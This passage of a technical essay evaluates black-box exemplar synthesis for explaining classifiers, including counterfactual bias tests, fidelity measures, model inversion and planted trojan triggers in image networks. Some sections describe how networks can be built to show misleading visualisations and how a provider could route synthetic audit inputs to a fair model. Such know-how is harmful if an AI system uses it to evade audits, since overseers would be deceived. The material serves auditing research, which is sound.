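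Also, the search's starting codes don't come from the prior, so the share of men among samples from the prior is the wrong baseline. Using the share among the starting codes instead would fix this but would not remove the competition.

If only optimised exemplars are available, a second set of searches with a different target gives a rough control. For example, one can run 100 searches for "high income" and 100 for "low income" from the same starting codes. If the share of men differs greatly between the two sets, the target affected it, and the generator and search settings alone don't explain it, though the difference can't be turned into a factor.

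Even a correct factor of 6 doesn't show that the classifier uses a person's sex. In the Adult dataset, Le Quy and colleagues found about seven times as many men as women working more than 40 hours a week, but only about twice as many men overall. A classifier that used only hours worked, and accepted everyone above 40, would therefore accept men at about 3.5 times the rate of women. The comparison shows which group the classifier favours, but finding out why requires changing the feature while keeping the rest of the input the same.

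### Measuring what else changes in a face

In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) used this idea to measure whether a classifier meant to recognise hair colour in photographs also relies on gender. For each photograph, they generated a counter-exemplar that the classifier assigns to the other hair colour. A second classifier then checked whether the person's apparent gender had also changed.

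For a photograph x and the opposite label t, the method looks for a code z that minimises

d(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(C(G(z)), t)

where d measures how different the generated image is from the photograph, ℓ is the loss used to train the classifier C, and λ sets the balance between them. The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second pushes it towards the other hair colour. An encoder supplies the starting code. The method then follows the gradient until the label switches.

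Joshi and colleagues describe the classifier as a black box, but their method backpropagates through it, so query access isn't enough. Computing the loss requires only the classifier's scores, so an evolutionary search could minimise it too, although nobody seems to have checked whether it would find the same counter-exemplars.

The confounding measure is the share of photographs whose apparent gender flips. This share depends on the gender classifier, so Joshi and colleagues adjusted that classifier until it made errors at the same rate for black-haired and blond people. The adjusted classifier was about 99% accurate on real photographs, but it could be less accurate on generated ones, which tend to be blurrier.

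One experiment compared two hair-colour classifiers on CelebA. The ordinary one was trained on all faces with black or blond hair. The biased one was trained only on black-haired men and blond women, so it could classify every training image correctly by using gender instead of hair colour.

| Share of faces whose gender flips | Ordinary classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 0.17 | 0.43 |
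| Black-haired men | 0.455 | 0.772 |
| Black-haired women | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Blond men | 0.143 | 0.148 |
| Blond women | 0.048 | 0.502 |

The measure ranks the two classifiers correctly. The clearest change is for blond women, whose flip rate rises tenfold. The flips also increase where one would expect from the biased training data. Changing a blond woman's hair to black should push the classifier's prediction toward male if it has learned to associate black hair with men.

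### A baseline far above zero

The 0.455 for black-haired men is harder to explain. When the method makes these men blond, it turns nearly half of them into women, even though the classifier learned from the ordinary data.

The overall rate for each hair colour is an average over men and women, weighted by their numbers, so one can calculate the share of men from the reported rates. For the ordinary classifier, Joshi and colleagues report 0.2430 for all black-haired people, 0.4550 for the men and 0.0159 for the women. The share of men is therefore (0.2430 − 0.0159)/(0.4550 − 0.0159), or 52%. The same calculation gives 6% for blond people, and the biased classifier's rates give the same two shares.

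A generator trained on such faces had very few examples of blond men. When it changes a black-haired man into a blond person, the result will probably be a woman, whatever the classifier responds to. The ordinary classifier may also have learned some of the correlation between hair color and gender, since its training data also had few blond men. The measure adds the two effects, so the 0.455 doesn't show how large each one is.

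The ordinary classifier is therefore a poor stand-in for an unbiased one. The biased classifier's rate of 0.772 for black-haired men is only 1.7 times the ordinary classifier's, so it is less alarming than it looks alone.

The biased classifier's accuracy is another reason not to treat the flip rate as a measure of how much a classifier uses gender. It labelled 91.6% of the validation images correctly. If the validation images had the same mix of people, about 32% showed black-haired women or blond men, who don't fit the link it had learned between gender and hair colour. A classifier that used only gender would get all of them wrong. This one could have got at most about a quarter of them wrong, so it must still have relied mainly on hair.

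A better baseline would be a rule that can't use gender, such as one that measures only the brightness of the hair. Any change of gender under that rule must come from the generator. If 45% of black-haired men also became women under that rule, the ordinary classifier's 0.455 would not be evidence of bias.

Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, came close to such a check. They trained one smile classifier on balanced data and another on data in which the men smiled and the women didn't. They estimated each classifier's actual bias from the difference between its accuracy on men and on women. Then they measured flips with xGEM+, a version of xGEMs with a better generator, and with their own method, DiVE, which also uses gradients.

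| Classifier and direction of change | xGEM+ | DiVE | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, towards smiling | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Balanced, away from smiling | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Biased, towards smiling | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased, away from smiling | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Both methods give the biased classifier the higher score, but their scores for it are far below the estimate. Rodríguez and colleagues treat the estimate as the right answer, even though it is a difference in accuracy and the scores are shares of flipped faces. The two should agree for a classifier that ignores gender or uses nothing else, but there is no reason to expect them to agree for classifiers in between. xGEM+ also flips 13% to 15% of the faces for a classifier with almost no bias, which is good evidence that the flip rate of an unbiased classifier isn't zero.

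Later generators have the same problem in other forms. *C-VCE*, the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), can change a classifier's answer to "male" by removing a woman's makeup while leaving her hair long, because CelebA contains enough long-haired men. Correlations in the generator's data determined which feature changed, but a reader might think that the classifier uses makeup and not hair length.

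Preferring counter-exemplars that change as little as possible would be the wrong solution, because if a classifier has confused hair colour with gender, a counter-exemplar has to change both to reveal it. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) criticises the common practice of counting changed attributes, which penalises the images that expose a spurious correlation. It instead measures how far the correlations between attributes change.

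### Changing one feature directly

In a direct edit, the researcher, rather than the search, chooses which feature to change, and then compares the scores before and after. Removing the red cylinder from the CLEVR scene is close to an ideal edit, because the rendering software keeps the other objects the same. Adding cues in DEXTER is less controlled, because a new prompt produces a new picture, in which other features can change too.

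*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) examines a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Counter-exemplars that raised the model's age estimate for young people often added glasses. To test whether glasses raised the estimate, the researchers masked the area around the eyes in other photographs and had an image editor fill it with glasses. The predicted age rose by about seven years on average, and apparently by more for men.

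This is much stronger evidence than the counter-exemplars alone, because a different tool made the change on different faces. But the editor also redrew the skin around the eyes and may have added wrinkles. Redrawing the same area without glasses would show how much of the seven years comes from the redrawing.

Unintended changes matter most near a decision boundary. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a person whom a classifier almost labels old. If an edit to another feature also makes the face look slightly older, the label may flip, and the explanation will wrongly attribute the flip to the edited feature.

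Tables and sentences are easier to edit cleanly, but a table's columns can depend on each other. Changing "male" to "female" in the record of a married high earner leaves a record with both "female" and "husband", a combination the forest may never have seen. "Husband" has to be changed to "wife" as well, so the test covers both columns together.

### A procedure

Applied to the suspicion about people born in Mexico, the whole test could go like this:

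1. **State the hypothesis.** It should name the feature, the direction and what stays the same. Here it might be that the forest gives a person born in Mexico a lower probability of high income than the same person born in the United States. It helps to write down rivals too, such as a response to low schooling or to any foreign country. Li and colleagues instruct their agent to list several hypotheses and to keep experimenting until it has proved or disproved each one.
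2. **Compare with the prior.** Draw 10,000 unsteered records, keep those that the forest labels "low income" with at least 95% confidence, and compare the share born in Mexico with the share in all 10,000. If the two are about the same, the Mexican-born exemplar was probably an accident.
3. **Change one feature.** Take a few hundred records, preferably real ones, and make two copies of each. One has Mexico as the native country and the other the United States.
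4. **Score both copies again.** Average the differences, and repeat the test with Canada or Germany in place of Mexico.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes steps 3 and 4 as the usual black-box test for bias, which changes only the group a person belongs to and compares the average outcomes. The extra countries matter because the forest receives each country as a pair of numbers, so it may treat Mexico like several other countries that happen to have similar numbers.

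Step 3 should include records that are not exemplars. An exemplar already scores above 95%, and other features may keep it there whatever the country is. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a score of 50% to 27%, but a score of 99% only to 97%. Records near the border between the classes are more sensitive to such a change, and a random selection shows how much the feature matters in ordinary cases.

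The test should also use different records from those that suggested the hypothesis. Someone who compares each of the 14 columns with the prior at a 5% significance level has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the columns are independent. The same false alarm is unlikely to recur in a new set of records.

If the two copies get the same score, the forest doesn't use the native country on these records, but people born in Mexico may still fare worse. Le Quy and colleagues point out that other features can act as proxies for a protected one, as postcodes can for race. For example, the forest could label more of these people "low income" because of their schooling. Measuring that requires comparing the forest's predictions on unedited records of people born in the two countries.

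## Measuring whether the exemplars are faithful to the model

Scoring each census record twice, with a different country each time, tests one conclusion about the forest. This is a test of fidelity, meaning whether what the exemplars suggest about a model is true of it. Researchers also judge exemplars by whether the model gives them the requested output, whether they look real, and whether they cover everything the model accepts. A set can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the rest, so each needs its own measure.

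### Four measures

Suppose N searches for class c return the exemplars e₁ to e_N. Target attainment is the share to which the classifier gives the requested output:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(eᵢ)_c ≥ 0.95]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. N has to include the searches that failed.

Realism is how closely the exemplars resemble real inputs. With thousands of exemplars, one can calculate the Fréchet Inception Distance,

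‖μₑ − μᵣ‖² + Tr(Σₑ + Σᵣ − 2(ΣₑΣᵣ)^½)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features that a separate image network computes for the exemplars (e) and for real images (r). The usual version has 2,048 features, and a few hundred exemplars can't determine their covariance. For a smaller set, it is better to mix the exemplars with as many real images and ask people which are real. If people are right only half the time, they can't tell the difference. A realistic exemplar can still have the wrong label, like a convincing picture of a cat that a classifier labels a monkey.

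Coverage is the share of the inputs accepted by the model that have something similar among the exemplars. Nobody can measure this over all possible inputs, since most of them are static. One needs M accepted inputs x₁ to x_M from another source, such as real photographs:

K = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[minᵢ d(xⱼ, eᵢ) ≤ r]

Here d is a distance between image features, and r is the largest distance that still counts as similar. K rises with both r and N, so it means little without comparison to the K computed from N real photographs that the model also accepts.

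Paired edits like those of the census records measure the truth of a conclusion. If the conclusion is that a feature f raises the score, one adds f to M inputs that the search didn't produce and averages the change:

Δ = (1/M) Σⱼ [C(xⱼ with f)_c − C(xⱼ)_c]

An irrelevant edit of the same size gives a baseline, Δ₀. The evidence supports the conclusion if Δ exceeds Δ₀ by more than chance would explain.

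### Why attainment is circular

Attainment is the easiest of the four measures to report but the least informative, because the search continues until the score is high enough. Barbalau and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded in every run, but so did the search that produced static for LeNet. Low attainment can reveal a problem with the search or the generator, but high attainment shows only that the search worked.

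An obvious remedy is to submit the exemplars to a second classifier trained on the same data. Research on model inversion shows how badly this can fail. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, define model inversion as using a trained model to recover its training data or private characteristics of that data. If each class of a face-recognition model is one person, an image with a high score for a class may reveal that person's face. Most recent attacks look for the code z that minimises

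−ln C(G(z))_c + λ · P(z)

where P penalises implausible results. Without P, and with a squared difference in place of the logarithm, this is the search of Barbalau and colleagues.

The two fields also share a problem. The first inversion attack adjusted pixels directly, but Zhou and colleagues explain that on deep networks this kind of search produces meaningless images with high scores. Later attacks therefore use a generator, and their success depends on how well the generator's training data match the private data.

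### Faces that fool two classifiers

Nearly all recent inversion studies count an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private images, also assigns the reconstruction to the right person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, checked this rule with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose image-and-text model with a different kind of training. They showed Gemini each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person. A false positive is a reconstruction that the second classifier accepts but Gemini rejects.

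They examined 27 combinations of attack, defence, classifier and data. In the 23 without a defence, the second classifier accepted between 41% and 99% of the images that the judge had rejected. Six of these show the pattern:

| Attack | Private images | Generator's training images | Judge accepts | Second classifier accepts, if judge accepts | Second classifier accepts, if judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
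| PPA | FaceScrub faces | Flickr photographs | 28.4% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub faces | Flickr photographs | 34.5% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub faces | Artworks | 1.6% | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| PLGMI | CelebA faces | Other CelebA faces | 73.7% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| PLGMI | CelebA faces | Flickr photographs | 48.5% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| PPA | Dog breeds | Animal faces | 74.6% | 89.1% | 61.1% |

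In the first row, the second classifier accepts 91% of all the images, but about 71% of those don't show the right person. For faces, its answer is a poor predictor of the judge's, and in the fourth row it accepts images the judge rejected slightly more often than images the judge accepted. It can also rank methods in the wrong order. Measured with the second classifier, 34% of attacks succeeded against a defence based on transfer learning, compared with 43% against one that removes some of the network's connections. Measured with the judge, the order was reversed, at 25% and 19%.

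Ho and colleagues attribute the false positives to adversarial features, which are patterns that raise a classifier's score for a label without making the image look like that label to people. Such patterns often work on several networks with similar training. As a control, they labeled random photographs of other people with a randomly chosen identity. The second classifier accepted less than 1% of these, compared with 89% of the rejected reconstructions from the PPA attack. This rules out the possibility that the second classifier accepts almost any face. But the control photographs hadn't fooled the first classifier either. A closer control would use photographs that the first classifier mistakes for the target, because two networks trained on the same data may also confuse the same people in ordinary photographs.

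Gemini, the judge, also makes mistakes. Four people each assessed 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. With people's answers as the reference, the second classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7%, lower than in 22 of the 23 set-ups. The images behind this figure may have been easier, since the researchers dropped those that people disagreed on. The problem is still large, but the highest rates may overstate it.

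Hiding the scores doesn't solve the problem, since the false-positive rate was still 79% in an attack that used only the classifier's labels. Assessing 71,880 images with this kind of judge cost only about $21.

### When a rejected exemplar is worth keeping

An image that would be rejected as a failure in model inversion, where the attacker wants the person's face, may be the most useful result in exemplar synthesis. Bărbălău and colleagues tested their search on a classifier of ten monkey species, using a generator trained on cats and dogs. For "common squirrel monkey", the search produced a cat surrounded by leaves and branches, to which the classifier gave that label with 99.37% confidence. For "bald uakari", a species with a red face, it produced a dog whose snout had become a red stain, with 99.98% confidence.

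Any judge would reject both. The classifier has to call every picture a monkey, so only its near-certainty needs explaining. Most photographs of squirrel monkeys in the dataset show them on branches, so the classifier may have learned to respond to foliage. That would be a real quirk of the model, and an explanation should keep it. Alternatively, the foliage may be irrelevant and the score may come from a pattern in the fur that is too fine for anyone to see. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a recognisable synthetic feature may work through such hidden patterns.

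Small edits to an exemplar are the best way to tell what its score depends on, and they require only queries to the classifier. The first edits are changes people would hardly notice, such as shifting the picture by two pixels or compressing it slightly. If the score collapses, it depended on fine detail. To test a visible feature such as foliage, one then replaces it with plain sky and, as a control, alters another area of the same size. If only replacing the foliage lowers the score, the classifier was responding to the foliage.

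If foliage also appears in exemplars made with a second generator, it is less likely to be an artifact of the first. But if both generators were trained on photographs of animals among trees, foliage could appear in both sets of exemplars regardless of what the classifier responds to.

Someone with the training data can also retrain the model from new random weights and rescore the exemplars. If the new model rejects an exemplar, the cause probably lies in the details of one network rather than the data. If it accepts the exemplar, the test is inconclusive, because the inversion results show that hidden patterns can transfer too. A more informative test would retrain the model on data balanced so that every species appears equally often among leaves. The foliage exemplars should then lose their high scores.

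### An example with 200 exemplars

In this invented example, someone runs 200 searches for "squirrel monkey" and 196 reach a score of 95%, so attainment is 98%. People who don't know the target then say which species, if any, each of those pictures shows. They see a squirrel monkey in 120 and something else in 76. Each picture also goes through the two kinds of edit, and its score counts as collapsed if it falls below 50%.

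| | People see a squirrel monkey | People see something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score collapses after barely visible changes | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Score collapses only when the foliage goes | 22 | 34 | 56 |
| Score survives both | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| Total | 120 | 76 | 196 |

Someone who treated people's answers as the test of fidelity would report that 39% of the exemplars were false positives and discard all 76 of them. That would remove 34 of the 56 exemplars that depend on foliage and keep 8 that depend on fine detail. It would also hide that 22 of the convincing monkeys got their scores partly from the leaves. Sorting the exemplars by how the edits change their scores keeps all 56 that depend on foliage together. The 12 pictures that keep their scores after both edits but don't look like squirrel monkeys deserve a closer look, since the classifier may be using a cue that nobody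 has thought of yet.

The next step is to test the conclusion on pictures from another source. Suppose that adding foliage to 300 photographs of cats raises the average score for "squirrel monkey" from 6% to 21%, while adding a brick wall raises it to 8%. Then the increase with foliage, Δ, is 15 points and the increase with the wall, Δ₀, is 2, so foliage itself accounts for about 13. Foliage raises the score, but the classifier still won't label most cats among leaves as squirrel monkeys.

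Measuring coverage requires real photographs of the class. If the classifier accepts 100 of them and 18 show a monkey on someone's shoulder, a scene that appears in none of the exemplars, coverage is at most 82%.

### Similarity to the class name

The same problem affects methods that describe a class in words. *UNBOX* treats the similarity between its five words and the class name (0.64 for ResNet50) as a measure of semantic fidelity, but also says that a low score may reflect bias in the classifier rather than a failure of the method. For the "space bar" class, "typing" may describe the classifier more faithfully than the class name.

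That is a fair defence, but it means the score can't measure fidelity by itself. We would expect a low score both from a good description of a biased classifier and from a failed search. A high score is more informative because the search never receives the class name, so words close to the name must have come from the classifier's scores. They show that the search found the right subject, but not that it found everything the classifier responds to.

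An easy first check would be to publish separate average scores for the test classes with and without spurious features. If bias explains the low scores, they should be concentrated in the classes with spurious features. But that pattern could also appear because the search is harder for those classes. Separating the two explanations requires a classifier whose quirks are known in advance.

### Triggers planted in advance

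Casper and colleagues retrained a ResNet50 on ImageNet after altering a small share of the training data, so that it learned 12 trojans, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class. Four triggers are small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network classify an image as a bullfrog. Four are styles that change the whole picture, such as a jaguar-like texture. The other four are everyday objects. For each of these, the researchers relabelled about one in 1,500 training images that already contained the object, and the network learned, for example, to classify pictures with a fork as cicadas. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a test set would hardly reveal the change.

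They then tried nine methods that synthesise features. Each made 100 images per trigger, and the researchers showed people the ten with the best loss. For each method, 100 people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Averaged over the four triggers of each type, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
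| TABOR, made to reconstruct small triggers | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Activation maximization, Fourier, inner units | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Activation maximization, Fourier, class output | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Activation maximization, pattern network, inner units | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Activation maximization, pattern network, class output | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch, made from pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
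| RFLA-Perturb, patch from a generator's adjusted code | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen, patch from a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE, real patches resembling synthetic ones | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method, RFLA-Perturb, is also among the closest to exemplar synthesis, since it searches a generator's codes. But it pastes the result onto another picture, and it uses gradients. The other methods also use gradients, so the benchmark hasn't yet tested a black-box search.

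The strength of a trigger doesn't explain how easy it was to find. The style triggers changed the network's answer 82% to 100% of the time, yet almost no method helped people identify them. The object triggers worked only 31% to 43% of the time, but three methods helped at least 70% of people find them. A generator that has learned to draw objects will readily draw a fork, but it is unlikely to cover a whole picture in jaguar texture. With all nine sets of images, people identified the styles less often than they would have by guessing, so the images were misleading.

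The ranking of the top methods is uncertain because results vary widely between triggers. For the fork trigger, 98% of people answered correctly using RFLA-Perturb, compared with 1% using RFLA-Gen. The standard error of RFLA-Perturb's average is about 11 percentage points. The researchers warn that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. People also chose each trigger from eight options, which is easier than naming it unaided.

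In a later competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), entrants had to identify four secret triggers without options to choose from. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and SNAFUE identified only the spoon. Both entries with a full score compared the altered network with an unaltered one, which an outsider auditing a black box seldom has.

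The competition also asked for images or captions that would help people identify the original 12 triggers more often than the previous best of 49%. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks a modified version of RFLA-Gen first, with a new record. The runner-up, FEUD, adds captions to its images. The captions recovered the fork, but the one for the apple in Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) describes someone holding a blue and green object. Style triggers were still not recovered.

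Class-wide exemplars may miss a trigger altogether. One entry's developers synthesised whole images for each class and found that maximising the class output tended to bring out the class's ordinary features and obscure the trojan. A search for images that the model confidently classifies as "cicada" will mostly return cicadas. These exemplars would be realistic and have perfect attainment, but none would show that a fork also produces the label. The winning entry's loss discourages patches that resemble the target class, and a black-box search could do the same.

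### Copying a model from synthetic inputs

If a second network can learn a model's behaviour from synthetic inputs alone, those inputs must cover a good deal of that behaviour. Bărbălău and colleagues tested this with Black-Box Ripper, which trains a copy (the student) from the outputs of a black-box classifier (the teacher). The method picks a class at random, searches for a generated image that the teacher assigns to that class, and trains the student to reproduce all the teacher's probabilities for that image. The generator learns from unrelated pictures, and the student never sees the teacher's training data.

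| Teacher's task | Generator's training images | Teacher's accuracy | Student, no search | Student, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Animals and vehicles | 94.2% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Monkey species | Celebrity faces | 77.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Monkey species | Cats and dogs | 77.4% | 65.0% | 71.6% |

A student trained only on altered celebrity faces correctly classified 69.4% of real monkey photographs, where guessing would give about 10%. This is strong evidence that the images carry most of what the teacher learned. A student trained on random images from the same generator reached 57.3%, so the search added 12 points for monkeys and only 2 for clothing.

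Accuracy is also an indirect measure of faithfulness. A teacher that is right 77.4% of the time and a student that is right 69.4% of the time could give the same answer on anywhere from 47% to 92% of the photographs. Reporting how often they agree, including on the teacher's mistakes, would be better. The fidelity of a local decision tree is a similar measure, based on agreement around one case.

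The student network's success doesn't show that people could learn the same things from the images. The student saw many images, received ten probabilities with each, and could use patterns that people don't notice. For example, it learned about monkeys from a cat among leaves, an image that would teach most readers little about monkeys. Coverage measured with a student is therefore an upper limit on what the exemplars can teach a person.

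### Privacy and theft

The search that explains a model can also help someone copy it or expose its training data. The number of calls to the model partly distinguishes copying from explaining. In Black-Box Ripper, an image that needs all ten generations takes at least 230 calls, so 10,000 such images would take 2.3 million. Generating ten exemplars with the search of Barbalau and colleagues takes about 2,600. A provider could allow thousands of calls for an audit and still make copying slow.

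Bărbălău and colleagues suggest that providers look for suspicious patterns of calls or restrict access to confidence scores. Restricting the scores would hurt auditors, who need them to guide the search, and may do little to protect privacy. Ho and colleagues examined an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and the judge still recognised the target in 73% of the reconstructions.

The privacy risk depends on what the classes are. An exemplar for "surprised" need not resemble anyone in the training data, but an exemplar for one person in a face-recognition system is an attempt to reconstruct that person's face. Because of false positives, earlier studies overstated the success of these attacks, but the judge still recognised the target in more than a quarter of the images in most set-ups. Auditors of such a system should keep those exemplars private, or study classes that don't correspond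 to individuals.

### What to publish with a set of exemplars

Readers can't judge a set of exemplars from the pictures and their confidences alone. At a minimum, researchers should publish:

- the number of searches, the number that reached the target, the threshold and the average number of model calls
- the rule by which they chose the exemplars they print, and the model's confidence in each
- the share of unsteered samples that reach the same threshold, and how often these samples contain the features under discussion
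- the share of exemplars that blind judges assign to the class, beside the same share for real inputs
- the number of exemplars, including rejected ones, whose scores collapse after barely visible changes, and the number whose scores depend on a feature someone can name
- the features that return with a second generator
- Δ, Δ₀, the number of new inputs and a 95% interval for each conclusion
- coverage of real inputs, or a statement that nobody has measured it

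These checks add few calls to the classifier, except for the second generator, which doubles the number of search calls. Searching for 100 exemplars at 263 calls each takes 26,300 calls. Scoring 1,000 unsteered samples, four edited versions of each exemplar and three versions of 300 new inputs takes another 2,300.

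## How well exemplars let people predict the model

Fidelity checks test a conclusion that someone has already drawn. They don't measure whether a person who has seen only the exemplars can predict what the model will do with a new input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs from explanations of it. Exemplars are at a disadvantage here because they show where a score is highest, which reveals little about the score on other inputs.

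### Two classifiers with the same best face

Suppose the score for "surprised" depends only on how far the mouth is open. A closed mouth gets the lowest score, 0.02, and a wide-open mouth gets the highest, 0.98. One classifier might keep the score at 0.02 until the mouth is half open and then raise it steadily. Another might raise it steadily to 0.98 by the halfway point and keep it there. A search for the highest- and lowest-scoring faces finds the same two for both classifiers, but a half-open mouth scores 0.02 with one and 0.98 with the other. Someone who sees only those two faces can't tell which classifier they came from, so the safest guess for a half-open mouth is 0.5, which is off by 0.48 either way.

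*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes that a reader knows which inputs give the highest and lowest scores, knows both scores, and may use any rule to predict the others. For every rule and every function that isn't constant, there is another function with the same two extremes for which the rule's prediction is wrong on some input by at least half the range of scores. The rule can't even reliably predict whether a new score is closer to the highest or the lowest.

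Knowing that the function is a neural network, consists of straight pieces, or never decreases doesn't help. If the function is convex (curves only upwards), the unavoidable error may shrink to a quarter of the range. Prediction becomes certain only for constant functions and for straight lines in one variable.

Knowing a limit L on how fast the score can change would also help. If an exemplar scored 0.96, every input closer to it than 0.46/L would then have to score above 0.5. But an outsider rarely knows L, and it may be large, since changes too small to see can push some photographs across a decision boundary.

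The proof doesn't depend on gradients or internal units, so it applies to black-box exemplars. Adding more exemplars doesn't remove the problem, because two simple functions can share ten peaks and still differ near those peaks. Geirhos and colleagues note that the argument also applies to real photographs that score highly, so it gives no reason to prefer them to generated exemplars.

The theorem is a worst-case result showing that misleading functions exist. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but how often training produces such functions is an open question. People can therefore do better than chance in an experiment without contradicting the theorem, but they can't know in advance whether their guesses will work for the next model.

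Testing a rule on a random sample of real inputs gives a weaker but usable guarantee. If a rule inferred from the exemplars correctly predicts the classifier's output on all of 300 randomly chosen photographs, one can be 95% confident that the rule fails on fewer than 1% of photographs from the same source.

### Networks that show the wrong pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They started from Inception-V1, an image classifier, and replaced the output for a class such as "feather" with a small circuit. If F is the original feather output, D the output for "donut" and k a number larger than either, the new output is

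max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. An added network, which they trained on both kinds of image, supplies E. Let D be 7, F be 30 and k be 100. For a photograph the first term is 0 and the second is 30, so the circuit returns the feather output. For a synthetic image it returns 7, the donut output. Activation maximization therefore draws a donut, while the classifier still recognises feathers in photographs.

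The researchers used such circuits to swap the pictures of all the classes and, in another version, to show the Mona Lisa. When they altered the whole last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The detector classified 99.5% of new images correctly.

A second method, which needs no detector, adds parts to an inner layer of ResNet-50. These parts stay inactive unless an activation exceeds any that photographs produce. Visualisations usually exceed that level, so all 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same image, while the model's accuracy did not change.

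These demonstrations used gradient-made images that start as noise, which makes them easy to detect. A face from a good GAN should be harder to tell from a photograph. But a provider that hosts its own model can more easily leave the network unaltered, put a detector in front of the service, and send generated inputs to a different model. For example, a company whose hiring model marks down women could send every synthetic application to a fair model. The exemplars would then be accurate for synthetic applications but reveal nothing about how the service treats real applicants.

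Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an auditor who didn't train the model can't rely on feature visualisations. I would put it less strongly for black-box exemplars, because an auditor can look for signs that the provider's service switches behaviour on generated inputs. One test is to submit real inputs and the generator's reconstructions of them to both the service and a comparable classifier that the auditor runs. If the scores for originals and reconstructions differ far more on the service, it may be treating generated inputs differently. Paired edits of real records are also harder for a detector to recognise than fully synthetic records. Running the model on the auditor's own computers would rule out a detector in front of the service, but not a circuit inside the network that detects generated inputs.

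### Different processing without any deception

Ordinary networks may also process synthetic images differently from photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations throughout an unaltered Inception-V1, using ten classes and ten visualisations of each. For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes.

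In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations had a similarity score close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class. A synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

The researchers conclude that the visualisations don't explain how the network processes photographs. This conclusion is fair for the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. Low similarity in the earliest layers matters less, because a pencil drawing of a cat would probably differ from a photograph in those layers too.

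This evidence doesn't apply directly to black-box exemplars. The images represented classes, as exemplars do, but they were made using gradients and had that method's typical repetitive patterns. A realistic face from a generator might well do better. Nobody seems to have tested this. An outsider can't, because the test requires the network's activations, but developers could run it on an auditor's exemplars.

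### Choosing between two photographs

The best-known experiments with human participants compare synthetic images with photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied feature maps, groups of units in Inception-V1 that respond to the same pattern at different positions in an image. In the main experiment, ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the feature map strongly.

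Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs they were also more confident, and 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. A single exemplar per class therefore informs readers poorly, and low-scoring examples are worth printing too.

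The task was easy by design, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. People can also solve this kind of task without understanding the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated a later version of the task but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking. Participants should have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. They could still work out from the least activating images what the feature was not.

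Photographs also did better when participants saw only strongly activating images, so this shortcut can't explain their whole advantage. A simpler explanation is that the new images were photographs too, and photographs are easier to match with other photographs than with generated images. Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs as the new images by arguing that people mainly want to understand how a model treats natural inputs.

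### Predicting the effect of a change

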